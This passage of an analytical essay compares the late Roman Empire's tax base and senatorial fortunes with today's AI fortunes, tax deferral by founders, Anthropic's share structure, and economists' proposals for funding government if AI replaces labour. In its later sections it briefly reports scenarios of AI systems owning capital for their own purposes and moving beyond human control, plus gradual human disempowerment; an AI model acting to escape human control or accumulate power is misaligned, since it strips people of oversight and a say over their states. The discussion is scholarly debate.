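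The East's richest provinces were also safer. Weapons and Warfare's *Decline and fall*, a post on a military history blog, attributes this to geography. The West had to guard the Rhine and the upper Danube, and an enemy who crossed either river could keep going. In the East, an army that crossed the lower Danube still faced the straits between Europe and Asia. The Goths destroyed much of the eastern field army at Adrianople in 378, but they could not reach Asia Minor, Syria or Egypt, where taxpayers kept funding the army's replacement. The Persian frontier was a serious burden, but Persia did not take Egypt in the fifth century.

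The Balkans help to separate the effects of geography from those of land ownership. Jones lists Thrace and Illyricum among the regions where peasants owned much of the land, yet both suffered terribly from Goths and Huns, so small farms did not keep invaders out. The eastern government survived the damage because it had other provinces to tax. Its treasury was empty after the failed attack on the Vandals in 468, but Anastasius soon restored it. The West's only large, sheltered source of revenue was Africa, and the Vandals took the best part of it.

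The East's wealth and safety are therefore the more convincing explanation of its survival, though not the only one. We cannot tell from two cases that differ in at least four respects how much each difference mattered. A western state with smaller private fortunes and cheaper tax collection would still have had to defend the Rhine, but it might have had more men to do so.

### Did fair taxes produce equality, or equality fair taxes?

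In the same chapter in Lizzi Testa, Bransbourg asks, but does not settle, which way the causation ran. Constantinople may have collected taxes effectively because no private families were rich enough to obstruct it, or effective and even-handed taxation may have prevented such fortunes from forming. In the first case, a government has to limit great fortunes before it can tax them properly, while in the second it can limit them by taxing them.

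Jones offers a third possibility, that the East was less unequal mainly because its aristocracy was younger. Most of Constantinople's senators began with ordinary middle-class wealth in the fourth century, while the old Roman families had a head start of five hundred years or more.

The Apions' accounts fit Jones's explanation surprisingly well. The gold due to their estate grew by 29% in about 45 years, to 18,520 solidi, even though they paid tax. At that pace they would have needed nearly five more centuries to reach 288,000 solidi, the gold income Olympiodorus reports for the richest houses. One family over 45 years is a poor basis for a forecast, and the match with Jones's five centuries is partly luck. But the example shows that full taxation did not stop a great estate from growing.

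Low taxes may still have given the Roman families their lead. Italy, where many of their estates lay, paid no regular land tax before Diocletian, so a senator with Italian farms could reinvest what a provincial owner would have paid to the state. By the time emperors taxed Italy like everywhere else, these families already had the money and connections to resist. Bransbourg's two answers may therefore describe successive stages in the West, where light taxation helped to create fortunes that later made heavier taxation difficult.

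### What full payment might have raised

How much the richest houses kept from the treasury depends on their number, their income, the tax they owed and the share of it they avoided. None of these figures is known, so any estimate has to combine cautious and generous guesses.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of houses | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Income of each (solidi) | 192,000 | 192,000 | 384,000 |
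| Normal tax as a share of income | a fifth | a third | a half |
| Share of that tax they avoided | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Extra revenue if they had paid in full (solidi)** | **19,200** | **160,000** | **960,000** |
| Infantry this would have paid for | 3,200 | 26,700 | 160,000 |

The income of 192,000 solidi is half of Olympiodorus's figure and well above Melania's. The normal tax rate of one half comes from the Apions' accounts for 540–542 and is probably too high, because those receipts seem to include some of their tenants' taxes. The shares of tax avoided are guesses, and the Egyptian evidence is consistent with zero.

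Numidia and Mauretania Sitifensis accounted for about 66,000 solidi a year in lost revenue, and Heather's estimate for all of North Africa works out at nearly 240,000. The low case is less than a tenth of the North African loss, the middle case is two-thirds of it, and the high case is four times as much. But the high case requires ten families to have owed 1.92 million solidi in tax, more than the 1.4 million that LibreTexts gives for the entire western budget, so it can probably be ruled out unless that budget was much larger.

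Where a district owed a fixed total, neighbours made up some of what a great owner avoided, so the treasury would have gained less from his full payment than the table suggests. But the table leaves out every house below the top rank, and twenty households with Melania's income would add another 200,000 solidi on the middle assumptions. Avoided tax could therefore have cost the West as much as the loss of Africa did, or only a small fraction of it. In the middle case, full payment would have covered the 20,000 extra infantry that might have changed the outcome on the Rhine in 406, but in the low case it would have fallen far short of their cost.

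### What the timing supports

Concentrated land ownership cannot explain the collapse by itself, because it existed long before. The West had very rich senators in the second century and still had a working army in the fourth, so something new must have turned this old weakness into a disaster. According to the extract that michaelgheller reposted, apparently from Wickham, the same is true of injustice in general, since corruption and violence belonged to a stable structure that had lasted for centuries, and the state was not obviously doomed in about 400.

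According to Jones, the Roman aristocracy grew steadily more influential from Constantine's reign onwards, and by the fifth century it almost monopolised the higher administrative posts. The people who owed the most tax had gained control over collecting it, a change that began well before the Vandals reached Carthage. This sequence is the best chronological argument for blaming the landowners, and it concerns their hold on office more than the size of their estates.

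*Demographic-Structural Theory and the Roman Dominate*, a study of long cycles in population and politics, dates the West's decline from about 350 and suggests that too many members of the elite were competing for wealth and position. If that is right, the landowners' part in the collapse began half a century before the invaders crossed the Rhine. But the field surveys that Heather uses show a crowded countryside in the fourth century, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline after 350. Archaeologists could settle the matter by comparing the survey evidence from the two halves of the century.

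The order of events after 405 fits Heather's view. Invaders arrived, the land they plundered stopped yielding tax, and the government then imposed emergency taxes. In History News Network, he adds that the invaders first destroyed western armies and then kept the government from replacing them, which let Anglo-Saxons and Franks take over Britain and north-eastern Gaul. Every step can be dated, whereas the landowner view has no evidence dated as precisely before 439.

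The loss of taxable land therefore better explains why the western government became insolvent when it did. The great fortunes may well explain why it had so little to spare beforehand, and the middle estimate suggests that this was a serious handicap. Those fortunes were a much smaller potential source of revenue afterwards, because Geiseric had confiscated the estates that many of the richest senators owned in Proconsularis. Even senators who paid their taxes honestly then had less income for Valentinian to tax.

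## Who owns AI wealth and how it is taxed

Historians guess at the incomes of Roman senators from a summary of a lost history and a few letters and biographies. The largest modern fortunes are easier to estimate because they consist mostly of shares in listed companies, and American law requires founders and directors to disclose their stakes. Forbes and Bloomberg multiply those stakes by the latest share prices and publish the results daily.

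### The largest fortunes

Most of the richest Americans are now AI owners, meaning people who hold or control large stakes in companies that build AI or supply its computing power. The table compares Forbes's wealth estimates for 1 December 2026 with the roughly $5.2 trillion that the US federal government collected in fiscal year 2025. The estimates come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026).

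| Owner | Main company | Fortune ($ billion) | Share of a year's federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | 890 | 17% |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | 377 | 7% |
| Larry Page | Alphabet (Google) | 244 | 5% |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet (Google) | 225 | 4% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 218 | 4% |
| Michael Dell | Dell Technologies | 194 | 4% |
| Larry Ellison | Oracle | 150 | 3% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 133 | 3% |

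AI explains only part of this wealth, since Amazon is also a retailer and Musk's companies also make cars and rockets. But SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, before selling shares to the public in June, and the sale briefly made him the first person worth more than $1 trillion. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *今年只有科技富豪在赚钱，马斯克独占近四成* (2026), gives Bloomberg's total for about 100 technology billionaires as $4.6 trillion, more than a third of the wealth of the world's 500 richest people.

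These fortunes look larger beside the revenue of a single state. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, estimate that the state's billionaires pay $3.2 billion a year in California income tax, or 2.4% of the total, which implies that the tax raises about $133 billion. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang, whom they count as the four richest Californians, had about six times that much on 1 December. (Saez gave unpaid advice to the campaign for a tax on California's billionaires.)

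These comparisons set total wealth against yearly revenue. California collects its $133 billion every year but could take a fortune only once. Olympiodorus's 4,000 pounds of gold was a yearly income, so it should be compared with what modern fortunes earn in a year. The figures in *California Billionaires* imply that the four men's shares of company profits, plus their pay and realised gains, came to about 5% of their wealth a year. At that rate Musk would have an income of about $45 billion, or less than 1% of federal revenue, and his companies probably earn less than 5% of their market value. A Roman house with 384,000 solidi a year would have had an income equal to almost a tenth of Hendy's estimate of the eastern budget.

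Fortunes in shares also change much faster than fortunes in land. Bloomberg put Musk's at $977 billion earlier in the autumn, $891 billion on 12 November and $813 billion on 25 November, according to International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). He lost $79.7 billion on 5 November alone, according to 凤凰网's *彭博亿万富豪身家一夜缩水1850亿美元，黄仁勋跌出全球前十* (2026). That is about as much as California collects in income tax in seven months, and he lost it because SpaceX's share price fell 9%.

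### Owning a company and controlling it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Reports of its value differ. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) gives $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, while *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives $1.27 trillion. According to the company's October filing, as reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. That implies about 17 billion shares in all, worth about $1.65 trillion at the closing price of $97.17, so the higher figure is probably closer.

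Seven Anthropic co-founders own about 240 million shares each. At the closing price, each holding was worth about $23 billion, and together they made up about a tenth of the company. But a company the founders jointly own holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The share pays no dividend, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. Anthropic warned investors that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

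The Long-Term Benefit Trust, however, elects a majority of the board. It has five seats for trustees and no financial interest in the company. The votes attached to the founders' share determine who fills the other board seats. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use the share, its votes follow the public's. The share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

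Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If all seven do so, they will own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the vote. They would look much poorer on a list of fortunes but would have lost no control. A wealth tax would have the same problem, because it could cover the ordinary shares but the vote would be hard to value. A founder can also have the wealth without the vote. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, notes that the company still calls Mann a co-founder but left him out of the voting group.

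### How owners put off tax on shares

Most governments tax a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells, so an owner who needs little cash can leave the gain unrealised and untaxed for decades. Boll and colleagues estimate that Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang gained $723 billion between 2019 and 2025 and realised gains of $11.8 billion by selling shares, equal to 1.6% of that amount. Their companies paid out only 3.7% of after-tax profits as dividends. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin sold no Alphabet stock and received no dividends, so they owed no California income tax on their Alphabet wealth, though each man's share of the company's profits came to about $10 billion over those three years.

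Delaying tax on gains benefits the owner even if they eventually pay it. Suppose $1 billion of shares grows by 8% a year for 30 years and the tax on gains is 25%. An owner who paid every year would end up with $5.7 billion. One who paid only at the end would have $7.8 billion, because the unpaid tax would have kept earning a return. An owner who never paid would have $10.1 billion.

Borrowing can help an owner avoid selling shares, and a loan is not income, so it brings no income tax. The Economist's column *Some billionaires pay too little tax* (2026) describes how an owner can borrow spending money against shares, and keep doing so as long as the shares grow faster than the debt. The four Californians barely used this much-discussed technique. Only Zuckerberg pledged shares as collateral, and he pledged just $3.1 billion of them in seven years. People who spend a tiny fraction of their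 wealth seldom need to sell or borrow.

European billionaires can also put their shares in a personal holding company, which collects the dividends and reinvests them without triggering much income tax. The United States has discouraged this since 1934 with a 20% tax on the undistributed income of such companies.

In the United States, tax on an asset's gains is deferred until the asset is sold, and gains made before the owner's death can escape it entirely if the owner dies first. Heirs receive a "stepped-up basis", so when they sell, they owe tax only on gains made since they inherited. The estate tax is supposed to make up for this, but it reaches only a small part of the largest fortunes. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) studied the estates of people on the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans. The estates of unmarried members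 reported assets worth only 39% of Forbes's estimate, probably because their advisers had lowered the valuations. Deductions, mostly for gifts to charity, left 45% of that amount taxable, and the tax took 39% of the taxable part. Multiplying the three percentages puts the tax at 6.8% of the fortune Forbes had estimated. For married members, the figure was 0.8%, because an estate can pass to a surviving spouse tax-free.

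A donor who gives shares to charity never pays tax on the gain and can deduct the gift from other income, up to a limit. The four Californians gave away $17.4 billion of stock between 2019 and 2025, more than they sold.

Companies can delay their taxes by investing. Normally a company deducts the cost of a machine over the machine's useful life. Under full expensing, it deducts the whole cost at once. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year before these deductions and spends $10 billion a year on chips that last five years. If it deducts a fifth of the cost each year, its taxable profit in the first year is $18 billion. With full expensing it is $10 billion, and at the federal rate of 21% the company pays $1.7 billion less tax. The advantage shrinks each year as the ordinary deductions build up, and by the fifth year the two methods give the same taxable profit. By then the company has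 postponed a total of $4.2 billion in tax, which it does not start to pay until it cuts its investment. If its spending keeps growing, as it has at many AI companies, the postponed sum grows too.

A company that loses money owes little or no tax on profits. Anthropic reported large losses in its October filing, along with $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Investors still valued it at well over $1 trillion because they expected future profits, which governments cannot tax until the company earns them.

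### What American billionaires pay

An effective tax rate is the tax someone pays as a share of their income or wealth. It is difficult to calculate for billionaires because their tax returns leave out most of what they gain. Balkir and colleagues matched 98% of the people on the Forbes 400 in 2010–2020 to their individual tax returns, using names, birth dates and states. They also used business, estate and gift tax returns. They counted every tax, including taxes on company profits, which they assigned to shareholders.

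Their measure of income is broader than the one on a tax return. It includes wages, half of the gains that owners realised by selling, and each owner's share of company profits, whether or not the company paid those profits out. Someone who owns 10% of a company that earns $5 billion therefore has $500 million of income, even if the company keeps all of its profit.

| Group | Total tax as a share of income |
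|---|---|
| Richest 100 or so, 2018–2020 | 22.0% |
| Next 300 | 26.6% |
| Richest 400 or so | 23.8% |
| US population | 30.2% |
| Highest-paid workers | about 45% |

Under different assumptions, the figure for the richest 400 ranged only from 21.7% to 26.4%. It had been about 30% before 2018. It fell after the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 cut the federal tax on company profits from 35% to 21% and let businesses deduct investments immediately. Many private businesses owned by the 400 then reported losses to the tax authorities but profits in their own accounts.

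The gap almost disappears if income also includes the growth of people's wealth. On this measure, the richest 400 paid 21.2% of their income in tax between 2010 and 2019, and the whole population paid 21.5%. Counting this growth lowers the rate for the richest, but also for everyone else whose house or pension rose in value.

David Splinter, an economist at the congressional Joint Committee on Taxation, argues that the main estimate of 24% is much too low. His corrections, as set out by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raise it to 38%. Leaving out gains that he thinks the study counted twice adds 3 percentage points, splitting family fortunes among the relatives who own them adds 8, and including state and local taxes that seem to be missing from the data adds 3. Splinter also lowers the average for the population from 30% to 25% by counting government benefits as income and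 subtracting refundable tax credits. In his summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), he adds that the tax system targets income, not wealth, so lower rates on the very wealthiest should not be surprising.

In *US Effective Tax Rates Remain Highly Progressive, Despite Some Economists' Claims*, William McBride of the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours lower taxes, objects to the study's definition of income. He argues that profits a company keeps are not yet income to its shareholders, so the study counts this year's profits but leaves out the taxes due on them later. He adds that 2020 was unusual because of the pandemic, and that immediate deductions only delay tax. The last point is right for a single investment, but a company whose investment grows every year can keep delaying its tax.

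The two sides also disagree about benefits. Zucman replies in *Why do billionaires pay much less tax than the average American?* that treating benefits as negative taxes lowers the rate for the working class but barely changes it for the middle class. Splinter puts the rate for middle-income Americans at 18%, so the two also disagree widely about the middle class.

Splinter's largest correction probably matters less for AI owners, because it applies mainly to old family fortunes shared by several heirs, whereas most AI founders still hold their own stakes. Boll and colleagues used public filings on shareholdings to calculate a tax rate of 19.5% for Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang in 2019–2025. McBride's objection applies to this figure, because most of the income in it is profit that the companies kept. But the low figure is still informative for a government that wants revenue this year,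 because it cannot spend tax that shareholders may owe in 20 years.

The same is true of charity. Counting donations as taxes raises the tax rate for the richest 400 to 35% in the original study and to about three-quarters in Splinter's calculation, which includes gifts at death. Donations may do more good than taxes would, but they fund an army or a pension only if the donor chooses to.

Some AI wealth will be taxed at much higher rates. According to Cameron, Anthropic's employees held options and other share awards worth more than $270 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. American law treats much of the profit on such awards as pay. If employees eventually paid 45% of that value in tax, the rate for the highest-paid workers, federal and state governments would collect more than $120 billion. The founders can put off paying tax on their gains because they bought most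 of their shares when the shares were worth almost nothing.

### Where modern governments get their money

The low tax rates on billionaires have done limited damage to public budgets so far, because governments raise most of their money from other sources. The table gives approximate shares of total national and local tax revenue, from OECD statistics for 2021.

| Source of revenue | United States | France |
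|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 42% | 21% |
| Social security contributions and payroll taxes | 24% | 36% |
| Sales taxes and other taxes on consumption | 17% | 27% |
| Tax on company profits | 6% | 6% |
| Property, including inheritance | 11% | 8% |

Personal income tax falls mostly on wages and pensions, and partly on dividends and capital gains. Work therefore provides more than half of the revenue in both countries, and consumption, which people mostly pay for out of wages, provides much of the rest. Taxes on company profits, which make up most of what the public receives from the four Californians, raise about a sixteenth of the revenue.

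Balkir and colleagues cite estimates that income tax takes about 2% of French billionaires' economic income, against 11% for the richest Americans. The difference is largely due to holding companies. When taxes on their companies are included, French billionaires paid about 26% of their economic income in 2016.

The study's numbers also allow a rough estimate of the tax revenue the United States was losing. The 367 households in the top group averaged $8 billion in wealth in 2018–2020, or about $2.9 trillion in all. They paid 1.3% of that in tax each year, about $38 billion, which at a rate of 23.8% implies an income of $160 billion. If they had paid the average rate of 30.2%, governments would have collected about $10 billion more a year. At the 45% that the highest-paid workers faced, governments would have collected $34 billion more, or 1% of federal revenue at the time.

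These sums have grown with the fortunes since then, and they exclude unrealised gains, which are far larger than the income. Even so, American governments depended much more on wages. Personal income tax and social security contributions raised roughly $3.5 trillion a year in 2018–2020, so a 1% fall in those receipts would have cost governments as much as they would have gained by taxing the 400 richest households as heavily as top earners. Finance ministries therefore worry more about forecasts that AI will reduce the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, than about the tax bills of a few hundred people.

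## Will a few AI owners weaken the state? The opposing views

Forecasts that workers will receive a smaller share of income have led some economists to ask how governments would fund themselves if AI did most of the work. Other writers worry more that a government funded by taxes on a few AI companies might have less reason to serve everyone else. Sceptics answer that wages will hold up, or that a richer economy will give governments more to tax even if wages fall.

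### If wages stop paying for government

The most detailed account of the fiscal problem is by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*. The two economists consider AI and robots that can do almost any economically valuable work. They do not claim that such machines are certain to arrive, but ask what a government could tax if they did. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

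*The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter version for policymakers, reports that about three-quarters of American federal revenue came from labour in 2023. It divides the change AI could bring into two stages. In the first, machines take over more of the work, so income shifts from workers to owners of capital and revenue from wage taxes shrinks, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output, for instance in data centres and power plants that serve further AI work, so revenue from taxes on people's spending may shrink too.

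Raising the tax rate on wages would not help for long. A labour tax cannot collect more than workers earn, and a higher rate gives them less reason to work. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most such a tax can raise, as a share of output, is *s*/(1 + *εs*), where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. The table sets *ε* at 0.5 for illustration.

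| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue at that rate, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

Total US tax revenue is about 25% of GDP. On these numbers, no tax rate on wages could raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%. Governments would be in trouble well before then, since no legislature is likely to tax wages at 87%. Wages could still rise in absolute terms if AI made the economy much larger. But a government that cared about inequality would want its revenue to keep up with the incomes of capital owners, and revenue from a wage tax would not.

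### What governments could tax instead

For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend taxes on consumption. They prove that a constant tax on spending has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on existing wealth. If the tax adds 25% to every price, someone with $100,000 can buy goods worth $80,000 before tax, whether the money came from a salary or from shares. A 20% tax on wages and a one-off 20% levy on wealth would leave that person in the same position.

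A consumption tax also does not penalise people for waiting to spend. If someone invests $100 at 5% a year, it grows to $432 in 30 years. A 30% yearly tax on the return would cut that by 35%, to $281. The consumption tax takes a fifth of the investor's buying power whether they spend the money now or in 30 years, so it gives nobody a reason to save less. A 37.5% tax on all consumption would roughly replace the revenue from every current American tax.

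In an economy without wages, people's incomes would differ mainly because some started with more capital. A very high consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, could in theory make everyone's spending nearly equal without discouraging investment. In practice, people would evade it, buy on black markets or make things at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think tax rates might have to be higher on digital services, which are easy to monitor, than on goods that smugglers can sell. If consumption taxes still fell short, taxes on the ordinary return to capital could help.

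The recommendation has a weakness when applied to AI owners, because the richest of them spend a tiny fraction of what they have. A consumption tax would reach a founder's fortune only when the founder or an heir spent it, which could take generations. In the meantime, the tax would not reduce the founder's control of the company.

Taxes on rents would reach owners sooner. Economists use "rent" to mean any return above what someone needs to undertake an activity. A government can tax it heavily without discouraging the activity, since the owner would go ahead anyway. Korinek and Lockwood's examples include unimproved land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, datasets that nobody can copy, and monopoly profits.

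It is hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten AI companies, and nine fail while the tenth pays back $15 billion. The $14 billion gain on the tenth looks like a rent, but the investor has made only $5 billion overall. A 50% tax on that gain, with no relief for the nine failures, would turn the overall profit into a $2 billion loss, and fewer people would invest next time. A well-designed tax would have to give relief for losses at the same rate as it taxes gains, which governments find hard to do.

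Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to five proposed taxes on AI. A token is a small chunk of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces, and compute means computing power.

| Tax | What the government would charge for | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax | AI assistants and other online services that consumers buy | First stage |
| Token tax | Text, images or video that AI generates for consumers | First stage |
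| Robot services tax | Home cleaning, delivery and similar services | First stage |
| Compute tax | Owning or using AI hardware | Mainly second stage |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | Mainly second stage |

The first three work like sales taxes, provided businesses are exempt. Without that exemption, a software company would pay the token tax and pass it on to a bank, which would also pay token tax on its own AI use and charge its customers for both. The other two make it more expensive to build things that raise output. In their article for policymakers, Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". But none of the three taxes they favour for the first stage is aimed at AI owners, and consumers would probably pay much of the cost through higher prices.

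A government could also own part of the AI companies through a public fund that holds their shares. The fund would earn most when AI profits were high, which is when revenue from wage taxes would be disappearing. Korinek and Lockwood see value as insurance in such funds, in schemes that give citizens shares, and in "windfall clauses", in which companies promise to share any exceptional profits. But share prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so a fund that bought at those prices would do especially well only if AI companies earned more than investors had expected.

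### Could a government tax AI systems that own themselves?

In the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine that AI systems own all the capital and reinvest nearly everything they earn. This could happen if AI systems came to run companies for their own purposes, or if a few human owners already had everything they wanted to buy. Taxes on wages and spending would then miss most of the economy, so the government would have to tax capital directly.

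They compare this to deciding how much to cut from a growing tree. If the government takes a lot now, people live better this year but the tree grows more slowly. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. That tax rate does not depend on how productive the AI systems are or what they are trying to achieve.

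Suppose the systems start with 100 units of capital and have 120 a year later, after spending what they want on their own goals. A 4% tax takes 4.8 units and leaves 115.2 to grow. With different assumptions about how people weigh present and future consumption, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11%, which would take 12.7 units in the first year. After about 14 years, the lower rate would bring in more revenue each year because it leaves more capital to grow.

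Commenting on a draft of the paper in September 2025, the Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl doubted that taxes would matter much once AI had moved beyond human control, and asked why the systems would allow anyone to collect them (Weinzierl 2025, *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*). The model assumes state capacity, but a government that had lost control of the economy might not have any.

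If people remained in charge, Weinzierl would worry less than the authors do. In a world of abundance, losing some investment would matter little, and most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits. He argues that these taxes also help to make the political and economic system legitimate, which may be worth more than the investment they discourage. He also doesn't think more consumption tax would be a shock, because most rich countries already have a value-added tax. In the published version of the paper, the authors accept part of this. They thank Weinzierl for his help on the point that existing tax systems may be fairly well placed to adapt, and suggest building a future tax on AI systems out of today's corporate income tax.

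Weinzierl is more worried about people who lose their work. Korinek and Lockwood's model gives everyone the same payment, but Weinzierl suspects that a universal basic income would be of limited help to a society in which few people had jobs. He suggests that governments could pay people to work, including on meaningful tasks that are unpaid today. Korinek and Lockwood would tie payments to work only if work had benefits that people overlook or that go to others, such as a structured day, social contact or political stability. That condition may well hold, so the two views differ less than they seem to.

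### Governments that no longer need workers

All these taxes require a government that wants to collect them. The economist Paul Krugman doubts that the American government is well placed to collect them, because AI is arriving when a few people already have great political influence. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) imagines AI appearing in the 1950s or 1960s, when income tax was steeply progressive and the government firmly enforced competition law. He thinks the country would probably have contained the damage.

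Krugman believes that wealth is now much more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He describes this concentration as both a cause and an effect of low taxes on capital and weak protection for workers. According to figures the Federal Reserve (2026) published in July, the richest tenth of American households hold 59% of the country's wealth, and the richest thousandth hold 15%, at least five times as much as the poorer half.

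Krugman's argument requires only that the people who gain most from AI can already influence tax law when the gains arrive, not that AI eliminates most jobs. He also allows that AI could provoke a backlash against this concentration of power, which might make taxes on the rich more likely.

Drago and Laine (2025) make a more sweeping argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people's work brings in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten whoever is in power by voting or revolting. A government that needs engineers builds universities, and a company that needs programmers pays them well. If AI can do the same work for less, the economic reason to invest in people disappears.

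Drago and Laine compare this future with countries that live on oil or minerals. Such countries often have poorer citizens and slower growth than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A ruler who can sell oil has little financial reason to build schools. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and still needs some workers. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago predicted that societies would be locked into the outcome within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most economic activity.

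But their own evidence shows that resource wealth does not determine how a government treats its people. They quote a study by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per head. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who feared a revolt had reason to build a welfare state.

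Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolts hopeless. If so, autocrats would have no reason to copy Oman. Drago and Laine are more optimistic about democracies and point to Norway, whose oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, so its example is most useful to countries that already have both.

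*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even powerful people could lose control. It says people keep economies and governments working in their interest partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed. States have relied on citizens to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and obey most laws without coercion. Following the historian Charles Tilly, the paper holds that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens.

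This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that lets AI decide, so it must do the same or go out of business. Companies that grow rich this way can lobby against laws that would slow them down. Drago and Laine expect a few people to end up with the power, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners might eventually be unable to understand or direct what their companies do.

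People might still stop the process halfway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Millions of people who lost their jobs would still have the vote for some time, and could use it to restrict AI while the economy still depended on other workers. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that the harm might not be obvious in time, because an economy can grow quickly while people's influence over it shrinks.

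### The case that wages and revenue will hold

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects the premise. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Trelysa Long (2026) argues that workers displaced by AI will move to other occupations, as workers did when industrial machinery and computers spread. Long also calculates how far the labour share would have to drop before tax revenue fell.

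Her model starts with a labour share of 57% and revenue of $4.7 trillion. A year of normal growth would raise revenue to $4.9 trillion, so the labour share would have to fall to about 52% that year to cancel the gain. To keep revenue below its starting level, the labour share would have to fall to 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year.

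Two assumptions make the test easier to pass than it looks. Long's results imply growth of about 4.5% a year, which is typical of the American economy only if inflation is included, so revenue could stay above $4.7 trillion while buying much less. Her figures also imply that taxes on labour supply about 57% of revenue, well below the three-quarters that Korinek and Lockwood report. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption in turn.

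| Assumptions | Labour share in year 10 below which revenue falls |
|---|---|
| Long's model | 21% |
| Growth of 2% a year after inflation | 39% |
| The same growth, with three-quarters of revenue from labour | 43% |

A fall from 57% to 43% in ten years would still be extraordinary, but people who expect AI to do most work would not find it implausible. Long's test is also harsher than it needs to be, because she assumes that governments would collect nothing extra from the profits that replaced wages. In reality they would collect something, and the amount would depend on the law.

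Long opposes higher taxes on capital because they would reduce investment in AI and research while China invests heavily. Semiconductor companies in the United States spend about 17.7% of their revenue on research and development, much of it out of profits. Korinek and Lockwood share some of this concern, so they advise against compute taxes for now. But they want governments to prepare for the possibility that wages will shrink, while Long opposes any change to the tax base that assumes they will.

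A related argument is that workers' share of the economy may fall, but growth could make up the difference. If AI makes the economy much larger, a smaller share of it could still be worth more than today's wages, and the government would have more to tax. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One quarter is too short a period to establish a trend, and even lasting growth would help the treasury less if public spending had to rise with it, for example to support people who could no longer find work.

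In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason to doubt a sudden fiscal crisis. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, wages would probably shrink slowly enough for legislatures to react. They still want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient rather than wait.

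### Is the labour share falling?

Recent American data support the pessimists more strongly than Long's long-run average does. The official labour share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that it was 53.7% one quarter earlier and 63.9% at the start of 2000. The share has therefore fallen by an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000, four times Long's figure. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the whole series, which peaked at 66.2% in late 1960.

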